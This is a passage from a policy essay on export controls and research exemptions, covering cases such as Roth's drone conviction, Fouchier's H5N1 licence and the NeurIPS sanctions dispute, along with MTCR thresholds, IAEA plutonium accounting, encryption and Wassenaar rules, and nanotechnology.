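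There is a sensible reason for this rule. Keeping a result from one student achieves little if anyone will soon be able to read it, but if a company can keep a result to itself, a government can also keep it from a rival. The rule has an odd consequence, though, because the company may want its veto for purely commercial reasons. Neither the scientist's signature nor publication by the group would change how useful the coating is to a foreign air force.

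### Roth and the drone contract

J. Reece Roth, an electrical engineer at the University of Tennessee, went to prison because of restrictions of this kind. He was an expert on using plasma (electrically charged gas) to control airflow. In May 2004 the US Air Force awarded a contract to Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a company run partly by Roth's former student Daniel Sherman, to develop plasma devices for steering small military drones. Roth worked on the project as a consultant.

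According to the Sixth Circuit's appeal ruling, *USA v. John Roth, et al* (2011), the contract for the second phase labelled several technical reports as export controlled and barred foreign nationals from the work. Roth signed a subcontract that acknowledged these controls but still proposed a Chinese doctoral student as one of two assistants. Sherman objected, so they agreed that an American student would handle the controlled data at the company while the Chinese student worked at the university without it. The separation broke down, and the Chinese student began to receive the weekly reports. Roth later tried to bring in an Iranian student as a replacement.

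Roth told the university's export control officer that the subject was in the public domain. She disagreed and warned him not to take anything from the project on a lecture trip to China. He went in May 2006 and took a printed weekly report, project files on a flash drive, and a laptop holding a proposal that contained controlled information from Boeing.

In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth on all counts, including fifteen of exporting military items or data without a licence. A judge sentenced him to 48 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*. On appeal, Roth argued that the devices were not yet military because the company planned to test them on a commercially available aircraft first. The appeal judges ruled that the controls covered every stage of a project whose goal was a military drone.

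Roth and Sherman had published a paper on how such plasma devices affect air flow, and anyone could use it. But publishing a paper does not make later data on the same subject public. If the Air Force had given Roth an ordinary, unrestricted university grant, he could probably have done similar physics with both students. His conviction is therefore a warning about contracts, and academics who do no restricted work have little to learn from it.

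The prosecutors also did not have to show that China gained anything, because export control law punishes the transfer of controlled technology whether or not the recipient could have used it. Nobody opened the files on the laptop or the flash drive during the trip. Even a conviction is therefore weak evidence that weapon technology spread.

### A licence to publish a virus paper

Ron Fouchier's influenza research is a much harder test of the European rule, because he had planned to publish from the start. In September 2011 Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his team had made the H5N1 bird flu virus able to spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers usually use as a stand-in for humans. H5N1 had killed about 60 percent of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people.

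Fouchier sent the paper to the American journal Science. A US government advisory board asked him and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, whose team in Wisconsin had done similar research, to leave out details of their methods. Experts convened by the World Health Organization favoured full publication, and in March 2012 the US board changed its mind, though only by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's paper.

The Dutch government had no power to review a paper as such, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), so it instead used the EU's export regulation, which lists H5N1 and the technology for making it. Fouchier at first refused to cooperate, according to CIDRAP's *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. But he faced up to six years in prison, and on 24 April 2012 he applied for a licence under protest.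 The government granted it three days later, and *Science* published the paper in June.

Fouchier then went to court over whether he had needed a licence. He argued that the research was basic, because its aim was to find the genetic principles of airborne spread, and that its methods had already been published. The government replied that the individual experiments had practical goals and that known methods had produced new results.

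In September 2013 the district court in Haarlem agreed with the government. The judges held that showing how to adapt a flu strain to spread among mammals was a practical aim. According to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*, they also held that exemptions should be read strictly and that scientists have no right to decide whether their own work is basic.

On that reasoning the exemption is very narrow. Most laboratory biology involves making an organism do something, and a court could call each such step a practical aim. But the government also had a point, because someone who wanted to misuse the virus would want the steps and have little use for the principle without them.

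In 2015 an appeal court in Amsterdam annulled the judgment without settling these questions. Fouchier had received his licence without conditions, so he had nothing to gain from an appeal, and the lower court should never have heard the case. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch researcher on science and security, told Arms Control Law that most people involved assumed researchers still had to apply for a licence.

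The practical problems are also unresolved. According to Charatsis, the European Society for Virology estimated that Dutch scientists publish about 100 papers a year with information on listed pathogens, and officials would presumably have to review them all. Van der Bruggen thought that a paper in a Dutch journal might not formally need a licence, even though people abroad could read it within minutes. Fouchier had also already announced the main result in Malta.

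No comparable dispute arose over Kawaoka's paper, because the US government did not use export controls. Using them would have been hard, since the American exemption covers openly published studies however practical their aims. That is convenient for scientists, but it means the exemption does not help decide whether a particular result is too dangerous to publish.

### Four days at NeurIPS

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) is one of the main places to publish AI research. In 2017 it published the Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. On 23 March 2026 its organizers issued a handbook that barred papers from institutions under US sanctions and linked to a government search tool. According to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026), the companies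 affected included Huawei, SenseTime, Megvii and Hikvision.

Two days later the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers not to submit or review papers. On 27 March the organizers backed down. NeurIPS (2026) explained that the tool covered far more restrictions than the conference had to follow, blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers, and apologized. The Wire China reported that the organizers had meant to apply only a list aimed at terrorists and drug traffickers.

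The conference organizers were worried about sanctions rather than export controls. The papers were meant for publication, so their contents would have been exempt from export controls, but sanctions restrict dealings with named people and organizations whatever the subject. In 2004 the Treasury Department's sanctions office decided that American journals could review and copy-edit papers from embargoed countries, but it warned that substantially rewriting or co-writing a paper might count as a forbidden service. A conference with cautious lawyers can therefore exclude an author even when the paper is clearly exempt from export controls.

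The ban would also have blocked incoming information, which is not what export controls are for. It would have kept Chinese companies' results out of a conference whose papers Americans read, though those companies could still have read everyone else's papers. According to The Wire China, Chinese researchers presented more papers at NeurIPS than Americans did in 2025.

The reversal did not undo the damage. On the day of the apology, the China Association for Science and Technology announced in a *Statement* (2026) that it would stop funding scholars to attend NeurIPS 2026 and stop recognizing papers accepted there. It kept to that decision after the apology. One Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many colleagues would not submit because they feared a NeurIPS paper would now count against them at home.

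### Does the exemption still make sense?

The Corson panel preferred what it called "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy. A country that does research faster than its rivals can let them read it and still stay ahead, and openness helps make the research fast by attracting foreign talent and letting outsiders find mistakes. Openness also gives the country access to other people's science, as when Lockheed's engineers read Ufimtsev's work.

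The harm from restriction is easiest to see in hiring. Nils Halberg, a biomedical scientist at the University of Bergen, applied for a licence to employ a Chinese researcher and waited so long that his funding was at risk. In comments to a reporter, quoted in Issues in Science and Technology, he said that a slow process pushes laboratories towards a weaker candidate who can start sooner. The Norwegian microscope case had a similar effect on a larger scale. The appeal court accepted that the research was basic, but the professor's career was over by then, and universities kept the strict checks they had introduced after the conviction.

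Critics of the exemption reply that much applied work now passes as basic. Van der Bruggen wondered whether fundamental research still exists in the life sciences, because researchers think about applications from the beginning. Charatsis adds that companies publish papers, universities file patents, and basic findings in some new fields become products very quickly. Scientists also have an incentive to describe the same project in two ways. Fouchier called his research basic when he wanted the exemption, and at other times stressed its value for vaccines and surveillance.

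This is a good objection to the European rule, which depends on a distinction between basic and applied research that few laboratories observe. It doesn't apply to the American rule, which deliberately exempts applied research too. But BIS treats results as intended for publication if the researchers are free to publish them, so the American exemption seems to extend to a visitor's tacit knowledge, the Corson panel's main worry about universities.

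The panel's finding that universities leaked very little is also old, and it was about the Soviet Union. In 1982 American policy was to help China modernize its industry, and the panel noted a general view, now outdated, that China had limited ability to pass civilian technology to its armed forces.

The panel's four criteria have held up better than its findings, but they no longer all support the same policy. In some fields, science now leads to applications very quickly, which strengthens the case for control. But the United States is now the only source of much less knowledge than before, and if China already has the relevant knowledge, a project fails the fourth criterion and should stay open.

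### Pressure to narrow it

American officials have so far attached conditions to research money rather than change the exemption's wording. A presidential memorandum of January 2021, NSPM-33, described the open research system as under threat, and the Biden administration then issued guidance requiring universities with federal funding to have security programmes. Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, described several further proposals in early 2026. The Protecting American Research and Talent Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in September 2025, would deny federal money for fundamental research done with certain foreign institutions, including any Chinese university that does defence research.

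A proposed amendment to the defence law for fiscal 2026 would have required universities to identify staff who did Pentagon-funded research related to controlled dual-use items, follow their careers after they left, and report any later work for designated foreign organizations. Congress dropped it. The proposal was intrusive, but it was aimed at the know-how people take with them, which the publication test handles badly.

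Funding conditions avoid the argument over what counts as fundamental research. A project exempt from export control can still lose its grant because of a partner. However, these conditions cover only government-funded research.

### European money for military uses

European governments are meanwhile encouraging the kind of research that is hardest to fit into their own exemption. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme until 2027, funds only projects that focus exclusively on civil applications. In July 2025 the European Commission proposed that the programme's successor also support dual-use projects. An EU regulation of December 2025 has already made an exception to the civil-only rule for a fund that backs start-ups, some founded by academics. SIPRI calls the new approach "dual-use by design", meaning research in which people consider and enable both civilian and military applications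 from the start.

Supporters think that Europe should no longer keep civilian and military research apart. *Making the most of EU research and innovation investments*, a report in favour of combining them, recommends research that is "as open as possible, as secure as necessary", with ethics and safety committees in research institutions. Many German universities have instead adopted civil clauses, which are promises to do only peaceful research. In March 2026 a court ruled in a Bavarian case that the state may forbid such clauses but cannot force universities to work with the military.

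The European export-control exemption covers research without a specific practical aim, but the new funding rewards applicants who can name one. Readiness levels will not help much, because a level 1 project may already have a military use written into its grant application. SIPRI wants governments to issue guidance on when such projects are exempt. Without it, a physicist who mentions missile guidance to please a funding panel may later have to persuade a licensing officer that the research was basic.

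The American exemption is easier to apply here, because a declared military purpose does not disqualify a project whose researchers are free to publish their results. European governments could adopt the same test, but they would then lose the power that the Dutch government used against Fouchier.

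## What export controls and safeguards need in order to work

The research exemptions determine which work is exempt from licensing. Whether licensing works for the rest depends on how precisely officials can describe an item, who else can supply it, and whether anyone notices when it moves. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is a convenient example because its list is public and its best-known threshold is just two numbers.

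### From list entry to licence

The MTCR's 82-page *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) divides its items into up to five parts: equipment, the machines that make and test it, materials, software, and "technology", which here means information. A government can therefore require a licence for a rocket motor's casing, the machine that winds it, the fibre, the machine's software and the instructions. The annex includes vibration tables and inertial measurement units, both of which India bought in Europe for its satellite launcher, and systems for measuring radar cross-section, which the builders of stealth aircraft relied on.

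Small differences in wording can greatly change what a control covers. In the annex, equipment is "specially designed" for a missile only if it has no other function. Equipment "designed or modified" for a missile may have other uses, such as a titanium-coated pump that could also move corrosive liquids in a factory. "Usable in" is broader still and covers any memory circuit built to military specifications. Drafters have to choose between a narrow phrase that leaves equipment useful for missiles uncontrolled and a broad one that makes ordinary manufacturers apply for licences.

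Officials then decide each application under their own law. The MTCR guidelines (2017) divide the list into two categories. Category I covers complete large rockets and drones and their main subsystems. Members apply "a strong presumption to deny" exports of these, and do not allow exports of factories that make them. Everything else is in Category II, where officials have more discretion. If a listed item could contribute to a delivery system for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the buyer's government must promise that the buyer will use it only for the stated purpose and will not copy it or pass it on without consent.

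The buyer's promise to use the goods only for peaceful purposes is the weakest part of the export licensing process. India gave Canada such a promise for the CIRUS reactor, then used plutonium from the reactor in its 1974 nuclear test. Some exporting governments send officials to inspect goods after delivery, but they need the buyer's cooperation and check only a small share of exports.

The catch-all control deals with goods that nobody thought to list. The MTCR's version applies to missiles able to deliver weapons of mass destruction. An exporter who already knows that goods are for one must tell the government, which then decides whether they need a licence. A maker of ordinary valves may thus need a licence for one customer and for no other. But a catch-all depends on somebody knowing the customer's plans, and it usually has a limited scope. As SIPRI describes the common form, it covers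 nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their delivery systems, and military uses in countries under a United Nations arms embargo. An unlisted part for a conventional fighter aircraft would usually fall outside it. (American rules go further for some countries, including China.)

Governments use export licensing mostly to permit trade. EU governments authorised €77.6 billion of dual-use exports in 2024, about 3 percent of the EU's total goods exports, according to the European Commission's *Report highlights EU's continued efforts to improve effective control of exports* (2026).

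### One missile with three ranges

The MTCR's founders chose a payload threshold of 500 kilograms because that was roughly the weight of a simple nuclear warhead, and a range threshold of 300 kilometres because that distance mattered strategically even in small regions. But a missile flies farther with a lighter warhead, so it has no single range.

Two formulas give a rough idea of how much farther. A rocket's final speed is v = u ln(m₀/m₁), where u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass at launch and m₁ is its mass once the propellant has burned. If we ignore air resistance, the time the engine takes to burn and the curvature of the Earth, its greatest range is R = v²/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. Imagine a missile that weighs 600 kilograms empty, carries 1,400 kilograms of propellant and has an exhaust speed of 2,300 metres per second:

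| Payload | Mass at launch | Final speed | Greatest range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 kg | 2,800 kg | 1,590 m/s | 260 km |
| 500 kg | 2,500 kg | 1,890 m/s | 360 km |
| 300 kg | 2,300 kg | 2,160 m/s | 475 km |

This missile can carry 500 kilograms for 360 kilometres, which puts it in Category I. A manufacturer could make it appear to fall outside that category by advertising it with an 800-kilogram warhead and a range under 300 kilometres, or with a 300-kilogram warhead, which is under the payload limit.

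Under the annex, governments are to take this trade-off into account. The annex also defines range as the greatest distance the design allows, with full tanks and on the best trajectory, whatever operating limits the seller has imposed. A seller therefore can't get under the threshold by programming a shorter flight. But a licensing officer has to work out what the missile could do, which requires engineering data that the seller may not want to provide.

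A threshold can also remain in force after it stops serving its purpose. By the 2010s some large surveillance drones could exceed both numbers, although their makers had not designed them to deliver nuclear warheads. Ford (2020) recounts in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* how the United States tried to get the regime to relax its rules for some of these drones, then adopted its own interpretation and began treating drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour as if they were in Category II.

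### Licensing what people know

The annex's definition of technology includes "instruction", "skills", "training" and "working knowledge", so on paper export controls cover tacit knowledge. But SIPRI notes that the Wassenaar rules cover information only if it is needed to achieve the performance that makes a product controlled. A week spent teaching engineers to cast a large propellant charge without cracks might therefore be covered, while a general lecture on combustion would not.

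Officials use the term "intangible transfer" for sharing information by email, download, telephone or teaching. Customs officers have no shipment to inspect, so investigators have to rely on company audits and digital forensics, usually after the transfer has happened. SIPRI says some researchers and companies do not realise they are exporters.

Montiel (2025), in *Intangible Threats*, points out that a recipient needs expertise to be transferred only once, and can then keep it and pass it on. He wants the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) to add a third category for expertise. Missile specialists would need a licence for any controlled information they planned to share in countries such as China, Iran or India, and software would block controlled documents from leaving a laboratory's network. The software might work for documents, but licensing planned disclosures would do much less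 to control what specialists say in informal conversation.

### How inspectors account for plutonium

Safeguards inspectors have something simpler to track. The IAEA counts plutonium in "significant quantities" of 8 kilograms, roughly the amount from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is more than the 6 kilograms or so in the Nagasaki bomb because the agency allows for material lost in processing. CIRUS could produce nearly one significant quantity a year.

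Material accounting works like a shop's stocktaking. Suppose a plant starts the year with 40 kilograms of plutonium, receives 25 and ships 20. It should have 45 kilograms left. If its staff measure only 44.6, the agency calls the 0.4-kilogram difference "material unaccounted for". The difference is rarely zero, because instruments have errors and some plutonium sticks to pipes. Inspectors check whether it is larger than those causes would explain. They also weigh and sample material themselves, and use seals and cameras so that they don't have to measure everything again at each visit.

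The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wants to detect a diversion of nuclear material before the state can turn the material into a weapon. For separated plutonium, it aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within about a month. For plutonium still inside spent fuel, it allows about three months, because the state would first have to extract the plutonium.

Even plutonium is hard to account for in some forms. Inspectors can count fuel rods in a reactor, but a reprocessing plant dissolves them, so the plutonium must be measured instead. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its staff can measure it only to within 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Accounting alone could not rule out that someone had taken enough for a bomb, so inspectors at such plants also need cameras, frequent measurements and a detailed knowledge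 of the equipment.

Accounting also covers only what a state declares. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear material while Iraq secretly worked on enriching uranium. In response, the IAEA's members agreed in 1997 on a model Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in states that accept it. The agency also looks for clues in published science. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) suggests doing the same for AI. This practice is an argument for openness, because inspectors lose evidence when a state stops its nuclear scientists from publishing.

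### Four conditions of control

Separated plutonium and large ballistic missiles have several features that make control possible. These suggest four conditions that a technology should meet before a government relies on licences or inspectors:

1. Officials can define the item closely enough to tell it from harmless ones.
2. Few parties hold it or can make it.
3. Someone can detect its transfer or its use.
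4. The parties that hold it agree to enforce the limits.

These conditions fit Harris's comparison of nuclear, biological and information technology. In 2016 only 15 countries had plants for enriching uranium or separating plutonium, and fewer than ten supplied such technology or reactors. By contrast, the Australia Group listed more than 125 pathogens and toxins, and laboratories of every kind used them. Cyber weapons need no special material or building. Harris concluded that without such "choke points" their development is nearly impossible to govern.

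All four conditions are matters of degree, and they affect one another. For example, five suppliers can agree more easily than fifty. The third condition includes both transfer and use because export controls have to detect transfers, while safeguards have to detect use.

A control can meet all four conditions and still do more harm than good. It can reduce sales, slow research and add paperwork. It can also create new competitors, as when India's engineers learned to make a propellant chemical that American rules had kept from them. Officials have to weigh these harms against any delay the control causes in the spread of weapon technology.

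### What the missile regime slowed

The MTCR is the best test case because it has operated since 1987 and missiles can be counted. In the late 1980s about a dozen countries were considering intercontinental ballistic missiles. In *Stemming the Spread of Missiles*, a 2012 review for the regime's 25th anniversary, Karp found four candidates left: Iran, North Korea, India and possibly Pakistan. Argentina, Brazil, Libya, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan had all given up long-range missile programmes. Knox (2017) compiled data on every country's ballistic missiles and also concluded that the regime had slowed their spread.

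Other specialists give the regime much less credit, and the Arms Control Association has published both opinions. *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* holds that the regime helped to suppress the spread of these missiles "to a remarkable degree". Another article on the association's site calls the regime's achievements "minimal at best and dubious at worst", and accepts only that the embargo contributed in the clearest cases.

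Argentina's Condor II missile, a joint project with Egypt and Iraq, is one of those cases. According to NTI, an American non-profit that works on weapons threats, the project's funding arrangement broke down at about the time the regime appeared, and both developments restricted the flow of money and expertise. The United States also offered Argentina computer and nuclear technology if it ended the programme, and Argentina did so in 1993. The case shows why the question is hard, because any one of these factors might have been enough to end the programme.

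The same doubt applies to the wider decline. The Cold War ended soon after the regime began, wars between states became less common, and large missile forces became harder to justify. Karp acknowledges this and cites an analysis which found that North Korea's missile exports fell more because buyers lost interest than because of controls. It is hard to tell from a count of missiles whether governments could not get the technology or no longer wanted it.

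The regime's failures are easier to interpret. About a dozen countries already had Soviet Scud missiles in 1987, and Karp reports that the negotiators gave up on stopping them and wrote the rules to avoid the problem. Scuds then spread further. Controls on cruise missiles weakened because these missiles share much of their technology with ordinary aircraft and leading members were using them in their own wars. Iran's missile industry kept receiving foreign parts, some apparently from Russia, a member since 1995, or China, which had promised to follow similar rules.

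Several of the successes also involved a bargain. Brazil joined in 1995 after gaining access to American help with its space programme, and South Korea joined in 2001 after being assured that it could keep building smaller missiles and larger space launchers. The regime seems to have worked best on governments that needed foreign technology and had something to gain by giving up the missile. By Karp's account, it slowed North Korea and Iran but could not stop them.

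### Centrifuges without a supplier

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who once advised the State Department, has made the most serious argument that such controls are becoming less effective. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he concluded that nearly any state could now build a basic gas centrifuge like those of the 1960s without foreign help or materials that export controls could block. A secret centrifuge programme is also very hard to detect.

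Kemp studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. In an MIT News *3 Questions* interview, he explained that the necessary tools were state of the art in the 1950s, but that ordinary manufacturing had since overtaken them. He thinks the technical barrier disappeared gradually in the 1970s and 1980s. Running a research programme is still hard, and Libya and possibly Iraq failed at it.

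In 1958 the US Atomic Energy Commission brought Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had helped the Soviet Union develop a short, simple centrifuge, to the University of Virginia to rebuild it. The commission then paid Union Carbide to develop the machine further, partly to find out how easily other countries might do the same. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, cites Kemp's account that a team of no more than 15 people mastered the technology within 15 months.

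According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, Atomic Energy Commission staff advised in 1960 that secrecy could protect only the latest advances. Equipment and material are easier to track than a design, so the staff said the government would also need safeguards on exported centrifuges and controls on the uranium trade.

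Kemp's comparison also casts doubt on how much time A. Q. Khan's stolen drawings saved Pakistan. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan took six years to complete its centrifuge, while countries that developed simpler machines themselves took two years on average. Khan had stolen incomplete plans for a complicated design that Urenco had already abandoned, and Pakistan dropped a simpler project to pursue it. Khan's later customers had the same problems. They also became easier to catch, because they all needed the same distinctive parts, and American and British intelligence agencies learned to look for those parts.

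If Kemp is right, denying a state foreign centrifuges may push it towards a simpler machine that it can build unobserved. But Iraq evidently thought foreign help was worth paying for. In 1987 it bought part of H+H Metalform, a German company that supplied machines, components and on-site expertise for Iraq's centrifuge and missile programmes, according to exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*. A state that builds one working centrifuge must also produce the thousands that a plant needs. And Kemp's finding does not extend to every way of enriching uranium. In the volume edited by Harris, James Acton records that the American laser enrichment programme ended after 27 years and more than $2 billion without a commercial process.

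Most countries that learned to build centrifuges never built a bomb, so Kemp favours a political remedy in which governments address the fears and ambitions that make leaders want one. Export controls can still help, because a badly organised programme may depend on imports, but a control on a fixed technology gets weaker every year as ordinary industry improves.

### Encryption: easy to define and impossible to hold

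Encryption software turns a message into a code that only someone with the right key can read. Until 1996 the US State Department licensed exports of most encryption software as munitions, because American intelligence agencies did not want foreign targets to use codes the agencies could not break.

Officials had an unusually clear threshold for encryption because the strength of a well-designed code depends largely on the length of its key. Length is measured in bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper must try. In the early 1990s, American companies could easily export mass-market products with 40-bit keys, which allow about 1.1 trillion possibilities. A 128-bit key allows about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many.

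Encryption therefore met the first condition better than missiles do, but it failed the others. Mathematicians in many countries understood the methods, and anyone could send a program abroad over the internet without passing a customs officer. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The Wassenaar members agreed in 1998 to control mass-market software with keys longer than 64 bits, but dropped that limit two years later.

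The rules also faced a constitutional challenge in the United States. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he would need a licence, and he sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech, and that requiring a licence to publish it was unconstitutional. In May 1999 an appeal panel agreed by two votes to one.

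The Bernstein case produced no binding ruling on whether the United States government may license the publication of source code, though it is often remembered as having settled the question. The appeal court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could hear the case. In January 2000, before they did, the government relaxed its rules, allowing companies to export most retail encryption after a review and letting people post source code online if they notified officials. A judge dismissed what remained of the case in 2003.

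The export controls on encryption covered source code on a disk but not the same code printed in a book. In 1997 supporters of PGP, a popular encryption program, showed that this rule regulated the wrong thing when they shipped the program's code to Europe on paper and volunteers scanned it back into a computer.

The policy probably delayed the spread of strong encryption in ordinary products, which was part of its purpose. But it also left weak encryption in products that Americans and their allies used. In 2015, fifteen years after the United States had stopped requiring export-grade keys, researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using these keys, which by then were easy to break.

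### The entry on intrusion software

Wassenaar's members tried again with a different kind of software in December 2013. According to the encyclopedia article *Wassenaar Arrangement*, they extended their export controls to internet surveillance systems and "intrusion software", meaning software that gets past a device's defences. European companies had been selling such tools to governments that used them against journalists and dissidents.

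The drafters left intrusion software itself off the list so that someone travelling with an infected laptop would not need a licence. Instead they controlled the systems that create, deliver and operate it, and the technology for developing it. But security researchers also develop intrusion software, because they usually prove that a flaw is real by writing code that exploits it.

When the US Commerce Department proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, it received more than 200 comments, most of them hostile. Under the proposal, a researcher in Texas who found a flaw in a German company's product might have needed a licence to explain it to the company. Google warned that it could need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences. The department set the proposal aside and sought changes from the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. In December 2017 the members exempted technology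 that people share to report flaws or respond to attacks. The American rules implementing the revised control took effect only in 2022.

The definition was faulty, and the members took four years to fix it. The researchers' objection also improved the rule, because the revised wording is based on why someone shares an exploit, which separates a warning from a weapon better than any description of the code could. However, officials have to find out the purpose.

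Better wording did not make governments refuse licences. Italy gave the surveillance company Hacking Team a broad export licence in 2015 and withdrew it the next year, after leaked files revealed the company's customers. In Israel, which is not a Wassenaar member, the defence ministry approved exports by the spyware company NSO Group.

### Wassenaar since the invasion of Ukraine

The Wassenaar Arrangement replaced a Cold War committee through which Western allies had kept technology from the Soviet bloc. Russia was a founding member, so it has a veto over the list, even though it is the state that many other members now most want to keep technology from.

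Russia has used the Wassenaar Arrangement's consensus rule to block updates to the control list since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. Some changes still pass. The arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records that at their December 2025 meeting, members revised the entries on lasers, cameras and ceramic composites, and removed some underwater lights and cameras that no longer had military significance. Members can still tidy and relax the list, but several proposed controls on emerging technologies have failed. The Geopost, a Balkan news site, reports that applicants have been blocked too, Albania by one participating country and Montenegro by Russia.

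The veto also held up the EU's own list, because EU law lets the Commission add only items that member states have committed to control under an international regime or treaty. Several countries introduced their own controls. Hogan Lovells names France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden, and Mondaq adds the United Kingdom. The lists differ in wording and coverage. EU law lets one member state require licences for items on another's list, and in July 2026 the Commission published the member states' lists together to make this easier, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026).

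The EU then worked around its own rule. According to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026), the member states confirmed in May 2025 that they had all accepted commitments to control certain items that Wassenaar had not adopted. This allowed the Commission to put those items, including quantum computers, on the common EU list in a new "500 series". In November 2026 it added a second group, including compact high-resolution position sensors and equipment for 3D-printing explosives and propellants. The same update relaxed some thresholds agreed through the international regimes. Rechargeable battery cells, for example, now need a licence only above 500 watt-hours per kilogram, up from 350.

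In September 2024 the United States introduced controls on quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and other items, but required no licence for exports to countries that had adopted matching rules. Some officials have wanted to go further. WorldECR (2024), a trade journal, reported discussions of a "Wassenaar minus one", a version of the Wassenaar Arrangement that would leave Russia out.

How much the veto matters depends on who can supply the item. If Russia blocks an entry at Wassenaar, the Netherlands can still refuse to sell it chipmaking equipment under Dutch law. The other members lose Russia's promise to control its own exports, but that promise is worth little if Russia does not make the item and may not keep the promise anyway. For advanced chips or quantum computers, a small group that includes the main manufacturers can do most of what all 42 Wassenaar members could do by consensus.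 The Australia Group, to which Russia does not belong, has continued to tighten its list. It recently extended its controls on DNA synthesis machines, lowering the threshold from those that can build chains of 1,500 bases to those that can build chains of 500.

Export controls agreed by a small group of countries are less effective where China is a leading supplier, because China has never belonged to Wassenaar and writes its own control lists. In October 2026, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), the Chinese government proposed banning exports of 14 technologies and requiring licences for another 26, across AI, biomedicine and solar power. A company with laboratories in Shanghai and Rotterdam could soon need a Chinese licence to send its results to Rotterdam and a Dutch licence to send them to Shanghai.

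## Nanotechnology: what a control could cover

People use the word "nanotechnology" for two things, and a control that suited one would not suit the other. One is the engineering of materials and devices with structures smaller than about 100 nanometres, which factories already do on a large scale. The other is molecular manufacturing, a proposal for machines that would build products by putting each atom or molecule in a chosen place. Most warnings that nanotechnology could cause mass damage are about molecular manufacturing, which does not exist yet.

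### Nanoscale materials and devices

Materials often behave differently in very small pieces, partly because a larger share of their atoms is on the surface. Solid rocket fuel, for example, contains aluminium powder. Halving the diameter of the grains doubles the surface area of each gram, so a powder of 100-nanometre grains has 200 times as much surface to burn as one of 20-micrometre grains. But aluminium forms an oxide skin that is a few nanometres thick and does not burn. On a grain 50 nanometres across, a 3-nanometre skin takes up about a third of the volume.

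Other nanoscale products are in everyday use. Fatty particles about 100 nanometres wide carried the first messenger RNA vaccines against Covid-19 into cells. Schoernig and Sauer, in *Emerging Disruptive Technologies*, a European Union course on arms control last revised in December 2025, put spending under the main US nanotechnology research programme at $40.7 billion between 2001 and 2023. They list lighter body armour, better batteries and more effective explosives among the military uses. Most of these improve equipment that armies already have. Kosal wrote in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* (2014) that the predicted new class of weapons "remains to be realized".

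Drug carriers are more worrying than armour or batteries, because a particle that takes a medicine into the brain could also take a poison there. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *An International Perspective on Advancing Technologies and Strategies for Managing Dual-Use Risks* (2005) discusses bioregulators, natural compounds that control functions such as blood pressure, mood and immunity. Experts had thought them poor weapons because they are hard to spray and break down easily, but better carriers were weakening that assumption. The same report describes nine failed attempts by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo to spread biological agents in and around Tokyo between 1990 and 1994. The cult had a harmless strain of anthrax and had never mastered spraying. Delivery is therefore a barrier to such attacks, and governments have good reason to watch technologies that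 make it easier.

### Drexler's assemblers and Smalley's objection

The American engineer Eric Drexler popularized molecular manufacturing in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reproduces his description of an "assembler", a box with a robot arm about a hundred atoms long. The arm follows instructions on a molecular tape while conveyors bring it groups of atoms, which bond to the unfinished product when the arm presses them into place. Drexler expected that the arm would be about 50 million times shorter than a human arm and could move back and forth about 50 million times as quickly.

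Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in Scientific American in 2001 that such a machine was impossible. Its fingers would be too fat, because a chemical reaction depends on perhaps a dozen neighbouring atoms and there is no room for enough fingers to control them all. The fingers would also be too sticky, because they would bond with the atom they held and fail to release it.

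Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers of this kind. His machine would hold a reactive molecule against the right spot, where it would react by ordinary chemistry. He pointed to ribosomes, which assemble proteins from genetic instructions in every living cell. In their debate in Chemical & Engineering News in December 2003, Smalley accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry. But enzymes need water, he said, and a machine working in water could not make a silicon crystal or steel. Drexler answered that his designs would work without water, and Smalley doubted that pushing molecules together would produce the intended reactions.

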